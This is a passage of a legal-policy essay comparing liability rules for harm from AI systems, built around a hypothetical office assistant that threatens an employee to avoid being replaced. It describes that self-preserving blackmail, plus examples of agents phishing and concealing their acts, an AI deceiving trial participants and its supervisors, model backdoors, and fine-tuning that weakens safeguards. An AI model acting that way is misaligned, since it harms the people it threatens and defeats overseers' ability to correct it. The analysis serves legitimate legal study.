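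The best argument for this duty is that only the developer has both the corpus and the money to do the research. Regulators could also compare results from several developers, which might help explain why the published experiments disagree. If every large developer had to do this research, none would gain an advantage by staying ignorant.

The duty would also solve the employee's problem with the purpose of the law, if the legislature stated that the duty was meant to protect people from harmful conduct by AI systems. A developer that never looked would then have broken a rule designed for cases like hers. She would still have to prove that looking would probably have prevented the threat.

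A serious objection is that the regulator should care about a model's behaviour rather than its training data. If post-training reliably stops a model from threatening people, the employee is just as safe as if the developer had changed the corpus. Requiring tests of behaviour would let each developer choose the cheapest remedy that works. This objection is a good reason not to make the corpus the main target of regulation.

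Tests of a model's behaviour cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and the experiment by Lu and colleagues showed that they can miss differences between corpora. Knowing what is in a corpus could help a developer decide what else to test, so some review of the data is worth doing alongside the tests.

A limit on the text itself would be much harder to justify. A rule modelled on China's might allow no more than 5 per cent of a source to portray AI as evil, but no experiment supports that or any other threshold. One of the Tice team's models behaved better after post-training because its training data had included bad examples, so a legal limit could even force developers to make their models worse.

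Such limits would also let governments decide which ideas may shape the AI models people consult every day. China's list includes criticism that harms the national image, alongside terrorism and pornography. Other governments would draw up different lists, but each would be under pressure to add whatever it found embarrassing.

A duty to investigate avoids most of these problems because it does not specify what the developer must remove. But it could become a formality. A developer might run a keyword search, train two tiny models, find no difference and file a report that no one reviews. To prevent this, the regulator would need the power to inspect samples of the corpus in confidence and staff who could repeat some of the experiments.

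The work would also burden a small laboratory more than it would a company that spends billions on computing. A size threshold like the one in Article 55 would exempt small developers, including most universities. It would also exempt some models that companies use in offices, and a model can send a threatening email without being among the most advanced in the world.

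## Liability without fault, and dividing it along the supply chain

Suppose the developer of the freight company's assistant did everything a regulator could reasonably ask. It searched its corpus for worrying text, added documents about well-behaved AI and tested the finished model for blackmail. Of the 100,000 assistants built on the model, 10 still send a harmful threat in a year, and one of those threats makes the employee ill. Since nobody was careless, a negligence claim should fail, and she bears the loss.

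Several proposals would make a company pay for her loss regardless of who made a mistake. If each threat costs its victim $50,000, the ten together cost $500,000, and the developer could cover that by charging each office $5 more a year.

### Strict liability for what a model does

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes strict liability as the main way to govern advanced AI. He was replying to a Lawfare article by van der Merwe and his co-authors, who gave tort law a secondary role beside regulation. Developers profit from their models while other people bear part of the risk, so Weil would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were.

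Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, explains why negligence law would not have the same effect. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat developers similarly, asking whether they used well-established safety techniques, not whether they should have looked for better ones.

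Few techniques for shaping a model's behaviour through pretraining data are well established, so developers' incentives to test them matter. Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, a developer need not spend $300,000 on documents about well-behaved AI that have only an even chance of preventing $500,000 of harm. A $50,000 trial would show whether the documents work. Half the time they would, for a net saving of $200,000, so the trial is worth $100,000 on average, twice its cost. A strictly liable developer therefore has a financial reason to run it, while a developer facing only negligence claims can probably skip it.

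Strict liability would also spare the employee from proving the hardest point, that a different corpus would have prevented the assistant's email. She would still have to prove that the email made her ill.

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, says courts could extend this rule to AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control.

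The rule fits an office assistant badly. It covers only activities that are uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm, but email assistants are ordinary products and the employee's illness is psychiatric. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The employee would therefore need new legislation.

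SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would suit her better. He describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. To make the developer pay under the bill, a victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

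Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Under the bill, if a jury would infer a certain state of mind from a human's behaviour, it would have to presume that an AI system behaving the same way had that state of mind, unless the developer showed otherwise. This would work well for the threatening email, where the intention is obvious from the text.

The foreseeability condition is more of a problem for the employee. Since June 2025, anyone who follows the news could have read that office assistants might resort to blackmail, so the developer could argue that the freight company should have foreseen the threat. That would defeat the strict claim and leave the employee to prove carelessness. The bill would therefore protect victims less as a tendency became better known. A legislature could avoid this by keeping the developer liable but letting it recover part of the money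 from a careless customer. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the bill also covers only people who were not using the system. The developer might therefore argue that an employee of the company using the assistant does not qualify.

### What strict liability could discourage

Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students becomes a successful thief. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft, but the rule would require it.

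Weil replies that governments can reward wider benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Letting developers impose risks on other people is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps dangerous projects as much as safe ones.

Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a model behaves. Suppose a developer earns $1 whenever its model answers a question about a safe dose of medicine, and the expected harm from misuse is $3 per answer. A strictly liable developer then expects to lose $2 on each answer, even if the answer is worth $10 to the public. A billion-dollar grant would not make the developer any more willing to allow these answers if it received the money either way. The government would have to pay for the right answers in the right circumstances, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing that well.

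This is a good argument against making developers pay for every harmful consequence of useful information, but a weak one against liability for blackmail, since threats are not a by-product of anything the public values. Ramakrishnan accepts that a narrow rule covering clear malfunctions would largely avoid the problem, though he thinks negligence law can achieve much the same result.

A strictly liable developer might also remove text about medicine, crime or politics from its training data if the text could conceivably encourage misconduct, because some of the harm from a less knowledgeable model would fall on others. Customers would notice some of the damage, but they might not notice that the model had become worse at helping crime victims or transgender people.

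Ramakrishnan also objects that a rule limited to "abnormally dangerous" capabilities would draw unclear lines. If the rule covered a model that can attack a power grid by itself, a court would have to decide whether it also covered one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to weigh risks against benefits, which negligence law already does. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes applying one strict standard to all AI harms. The Rhode Island bill mostly avoids this problem by relying on wrongs the law already defines.

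Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about behaviour that nobody could predict. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks negligence law cannot deal with a model's unexpected misconduct if no known precaution would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a judge remarked that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

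These cases support Ramakrishnan when a model is too dangerous to sell, but they don't help someone injured by a useful model with a small remaining risk. A court would probably think it reasonable to sell an assistant that helps 100,000 offices and threatens people in 10 of them, so only liability without fault would compensate the people in those 10 offices.

### Losses too large to pay

Another objection is that a disaster could cause more harm than a developer can pay for. A single threat will not bankrupt a developer, but an agent that resists replacement could do far more damage if it controlled more than an inbox. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. Even under strict liability, that developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. The table gives his figures for three levels of precaution and the expected costs calculated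 from them, in millions of dollars.

| Precautions | Their cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's cost if a court accepts that it took care | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | Not applicable | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 10 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

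Comprehensive precautions would be better for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic ones, because going further would mainly protect people it could never afford to compensate.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives better incentives, because a developer that takes enough care can keep its assets. Here, that depends on which precautions courts require. If they required the advanced precautions, the developer would adopt them for $50 million, since choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy would cost it $60 million on average. If they required the comprehensive precautions, ignoring them would be cheaper, so negligence liability is not enough by itself either.

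Weil would use punitive damages to charge for disasters before they happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, each of whom loses $100,000. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

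0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

The award covers the whole risk only if such a lawsuit was certain. If the chance had been one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference.

American law is a long way from allowing this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts seldom let them greatly exceed compensation, whereas Weil's example multiplies compensation by 200. He acknowledges that estimating the chance of a catastrophe is very difficult, but argues that every policy to reduce the risk depends on such an estimate. A jury making the estimate would at least know how one system had failed.

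The employee might have the kind of case Weil has in mind, because an assistant that blackmails someone to avoid replacement could plausibly do something worse with more power. But huge awards might lead developers to remove the warning sign and leave the underlying tendency alone, as narrow training on blackmail scenarios partly did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the summary of his proposal, Weil answers this worry by awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court would then need evidence about which kinds of training improve a model's conduct generally, which researchers still dispute.

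### The assistant as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts its staff commit at work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Some scholars would extend this to AI, so that a company would have to pay damages whenever its model did something that would be a tort if a person did it.

If blackmail were treated as a wrong by the assistant itself, the employee would not have to prove that the developer had a duty to protect her from psychiatric harm. Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage, and sees little difficulty in saying that an agent pursuing goals has intentions in the legal sense, whether or not it is conscious.

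But an employer is liable only for what a worker does within the scope of the job. Under an influential summary of American law, this excludes an independent course of conduct that the worker does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. An AI assistant that makes threats to save itself seems to be acting for its own ends. In one of Anthropic's tests, however, the model justified its blackmail by citing the goal in its instructions. A company's liability could therefore depend on which justification the model happened to write down.

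It is also unclear who the employer is. The freight company gives the assistant its daily work, while the developer may host the model and can change or withdraw it. Ramakrishnan thinks that if the developer released the weights openly, a copy on someone else's computer no longer acts on the developer's behalf. He compares the developer to a charity that trains a young man for work and is not liable for what the man later does while working for another company.

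When a model makes a careless mistake, treating it like an employee can even excuse the company that gave it bad information. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it an unreliable database. The model might have behaved reasonably given that database, so there would be no wrong for which the developer was vicariously liable. A corpus full of bad medical advice would raise the same difficulty. A test of whether the model behaved reasonably is therefore poorly suited to faults that come from its training data.

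Vicarious liability might also distort developers' choice of precautions by giving them a reason to train caution into the model even when an external safeguard, such as checking users' identities, would work as well or better.

### The company's own words

A simpler approach is to treat what an AI system writes as a statement by the company that publishes it. In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for the AI summaries shown with its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defences that users can check the information themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

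Schneier compares the ruling with the older distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company is not responsible for the words it carries for other people, but a newspaper is responsible for the words it chooses to print. Ordinary search results link to other people's pages, while an AI summary rewrites them, so he thinks Google is in the newspaper's position when it shows a summary.

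He also cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's promises just as it is for the rest of its website.

Under these decisions, a company that publishes a model's output has a weak defence if it says the model learned the content from the web. But the decisions concern information that companies gave to the public, and they settle whose statement the output was without settling what makes a statement unlawful. They also place liability on the company that deploys the system. Google both built and deployed its summaries, so the question of how to divide responsibility between developer and deployer did not arise.

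The threatening email would count as the freight company's statement, as if a manager had sent it. The developer would be affected only indirectly, if customers demanded compensation or moved to a safer model. A few large customers who buy most of a developer's services could exert strong pressure this way, but a small freight company has little bargaining power and no access to the training corpus.

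Schneier supports the ruling partly because liability would push Google to make its summaries more accurate. Tests found mistakes in about 10 per cent of them, which he calculates would mean 16,000 erroneous summaries every second at 5 trillion searches a year. That figure assumes every search produces a summary. But even a very low rate of harmful errors would lead to many claims, and a company might respond by removing the feature instead of improving it.

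### Insurance and compensation funds

The employee may already have a claim that doesn't require her to prove fault. American employers generally have to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays medical bills and part of an injured worker's lost wages. In return, workers usually cannot sue their employer for carelessness. States differ on whether the insurance covers a psychiatric illness without a physical injury. If her state's does, she could be paid fairly quickly without anyone examining the corpus, and she could still sue the developer.

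Workers' compensation would do little to make the model safer, because the freight company pays the premiums rather than the developer. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, and to carry more as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its model unless it could get an affordable policy or raise enough capital from investors. The insurer would have money at stake and might be more cautious than the developer. It could ask for results from blackmail tests or comparisons of filtered and unfiltered corpora before setting a price.

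Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that liability without fault is suitable only in some areas, depending on what kind of risk remains after everyone has taken care, who can reduce that risk and who can insure it. He thinks it is unsuitable for financial advice, because advisers cannot control markets, and a falling market hurts many customers at once.

An inherited tendency to make threats passes part of the test, since the developer can reduce it. Insurance is harder because every customer's assistant uses the same weights. If each of 100,000 assistants independently had a 0.04 per cent chance of sending a harmful threat in a year, the insurer could expect about 40 claims at $50,000 each, or $2 million, and the total would seldom be far from that. If instead there were a 1 per cent chance each year of an update that made 4,000 assistants send threats, and otherwise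 none did, the average would still be 40 claims a year, but in a bad year the insurer would owe $200 million. It would need much larger reserves or would limit its cover.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear power companies to buy insurance and limits their liability for losses beyond it. Weil opposes copying this for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe, so developers should continue to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

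A public compensation fund could pay victims without a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan thinks there is a case for one, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but sees no reason to limit it to injuries caused by AI. A fund would serve the employee well if she only wanted money. A flat levy on developers would do little to improve training data, so the levy would have to depend on each model's record. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a different fund, which would receive part of any punitive damages and support AI safety. This fund could pay for the large experiments on training data that few universities can afford.

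### Structural and instructional defects

Once the law requires somebody to pay, it still has to determine who owes how much. Suppose one company pretrained the model, a second turned it into an office assistant, and the freight company connected it to the inbox.

Stanford Law School's *The Foundry Problem* would divide liability using its distinction between structural and instructional defects. The provider of the base model would answer for structural defects, such as biases, recoverable private data and backdoors, because companies further down the chain cannot repair them. Fine-tuners and deployers would answer for the instructional defects they introduce.

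The division works well for a well-hidden backdoor, because a company that fine-tunes the model has little chance of finding it. It also works for a debt-collection firm that tells its chatbot to frighten people. The employee's case lies between these examples. The tendency is structural in origin because it came from web text. But better post-training could probably have removed it, so the reason for blaming only the base model's provider does not apply.

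It makes more sense to base liability on which company could have discovered the danger and dealt with it at reasonable cost than on which could have removed the tendency. Almost any company in the chain could have retrained the model or blocked its outgoing messages. Most of the loss should fall on the base model's provider if it sold the model as ready for office work. If the provider clearly described it as an unfinished research model with no safety training, the company that turned it into a commercial assistant should bear more, because that company took on the job of making the model safe.

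Fine-tuning can also expose a tendency that earlier training had suppressed. Maini's team found that even training on school mathematics can weaken a model's safeguards. If the second company's fine-tuning exposed such a tendency in the assistant, the threat would be structural because the tendency came from the corpus, and instructional because the company removed the safeguard against it. The base model's provider should pay a large share if it offered fine-tuning as a service without warning of this effect. The fine-tuner should pay more if it knew about the effect and did not test the model again.

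Ramakrishnan gives a clearer case for blaming the fine-tuner, in which a university obtains a developer's model and carelessly trains it to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks the university may be liable but the developer should not be, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. He compares this to cases where courts refused to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable for another company's defective product. The comparison would not apply to a developer whose model was already defective before the fine-tuning.

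The employee should not have to work out these shares before she is paid. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the whole amount from any liable company, which can then claim contributions from the others. Suppose a court divided a $50,000 loss so that the base model's provider owed $30,000 (60 per cent), the assistant's maker $15,000 (30 per cent) and the freight company $5,000 (10 per cent). If the assistant's maker was bankrupt, the other two would cover its $15,000. Many American states have restricted this rule, so in some of them the employee would lose that money.

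### When a modified model becomes someone else's

The European Union uses different tests for regulation and compensation. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification.

Few companies that fine-tune models will reach that level. For a model with 100 billion weights that only just counts as posing systemic risk, the threshold would be about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰, thousands of times fewer. Yet Baines and colleagues reversed the behaviour of a small model by changing 164 training examples. The amount of computing is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

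The test in the Product Liability Directive is based on the modification's effect instead. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. One way a modification can be substantial is by creating a new hazard or increasing the risk in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee. A small amount of fine-tuning could therefore make a company liable for the whole product. If the developer authorised the change, for example through its own fine-tuning service, the modification arguably remained within its control, and the employee could claim against the developer as well.

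### Suppliers of data

Suppliers of training data are further from the harm. One example is LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned links to images, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022 and developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding over 3,200 entries suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material, about 1,000 of which other organisations had confirmed. LAION withdrew the collection. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 suspect links, but this did not change models already trained on the original.

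A claim against a supplier would be fairly strong in such a case. The images themselves are illegal, and child-protection groups keep lists of digital fingerprints that software can use to recognise known ones. Spreading links to the images also harms the children in them, whatever a model later learns. By contrast, stories about blackmailing computers are legal, no list of dangerous ones exists, and the employee was harmed only after several other companies had made their own decisions.

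Ramakrishnan sees a compelling case for holding a data supplier liable along with the developer if a model commits fraud because the supplier was extremely careless in preparing the model's fine-tuning data. He suggests that many companies other than the developer should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. This limit seems sensible for web datasets, since a supplier often gives them away and cannot know what else a developer will use. A supplier that falsely advertised its text as checked for material encouraging misconduct would deserve less protection.

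Strict liability would be much harder to justify, because it could stop non-profits from publishing the datasets that let outsiders study pretraining, while large developers continued to collect text in private. The European Directive probably does not impose strict liability, because its preamble states that information is not a product.

### Sharing the loss by market share

When many developers train on the same crawl, it may seem fair for all of them to share liability for what their models learn from it. American courts have divided liability in a similar way for DES, a drug that women took during pregnancy. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later and often could not discover which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed the daughters to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company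 had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question.

The employee does not need this rule, because she can find out which model wrote the email. A shared crawl makes it uncertain where the tendency came from, but not which company sold the model. The rule could be useful when nobody knows which model did the damage, for example if an anonymous agent running on downloaded weights published private letters and disappeared.

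Even then, models differ in ways that DES pills did not. For example, three developers might have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, with models that produce 1, 4 and 10 threats per 100,000 users respectively.

| Developer | Market share (%) | Threats per 100,000 users | Share of all threats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 14 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 32 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 54 |

If the three paid according to market share, A would pay half the cost although its model made only 14 per cent of the threats. It would gain little from improving its corpus, because its competitors would share the savings. A court could instead weight each company's share by how often its model made threats in independent tests. That would be fairer and reward improvements, but it would need more reliable tests than researchers have now.

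### Bills and withdrawn proposals

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and allow people to sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would settle whether the assistant is a product, but the employee would still have to show what was wrong with its design.

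Rhode Island's SB 358, which was before a Senate committee in June 2025, would make developers pay for some harm without proof of fault, while California's SB 813 would have protected developers that followed standards set by outside bodies. In AI Frontiers, the law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to apply such laws consistently, and that small developers could not afford to keep up with fifty sets of rules. Weil replies that strict liability avoids most of this problem because it does not require specific precautions and would give companies the same reason to prevent harm in every state that adopted it.

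The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The proposal would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation, but they would usually still have had to prove fault. In 2020, the European Parliament had recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI.

Calls for new legislation returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents had reached outside organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Risto Uuk told Jahangir in October that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law, which may leave people and businesses without full protection when a company's experiment harms them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the Act mainly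 aims to prevent harm and punish companies that break its rules, and a fine paid to a regulator would not replace the employee's wages.

### The rules applied to the threatening email

The table compares these rules with negligence and European product liability in a case where the developer supplied the model, the freight company deployed it and nobody told the model to make threats.

| Rule | Who would pay | What the employee must prove | What the developer is encouraged to do about its corpus |
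|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any company that was careless | A duty of care, carelessness, and that more care would have prevented her illness | Follow established practice and keep records |
| European product liability | The developer and the assistant's manufacturer | A defect that caused her illness | Reduce the tendency, through the corpus or later training |
| Strict liability on Rhode Island's model | The developer | That a human who sent the threat would have committed a tort, and that nobody further down the chain intended or should have foreseen it | Look for any change that costs less than the harm it prevents |
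| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | Also that the threat revealed a risk of uninsurable disaster | Study broad tendencies, if the award depends on them |
| Vicarious liability | The freight company, or possibly the developer | That the threat would be a tort and was part of the assistant's job | Change the model, even if an outside safeguard would work better |
| Output as the company's own statement | The freight company, unless workers' compensation law prevents a lawsuit | That the assistant wrote for the company and the threat was unlawful | Whatever customers demand |
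| Compulsory liability insurance | The developer's insurer | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | Run the tests the insurer asks for |
| Compensation fund | The fund | That an AI system caused her illness | Very little, unless the levy depends on the model's record |
| Market-share liability | Nobody, because she can identify the model | Not applicable | Very little, unless each share depends on test results |
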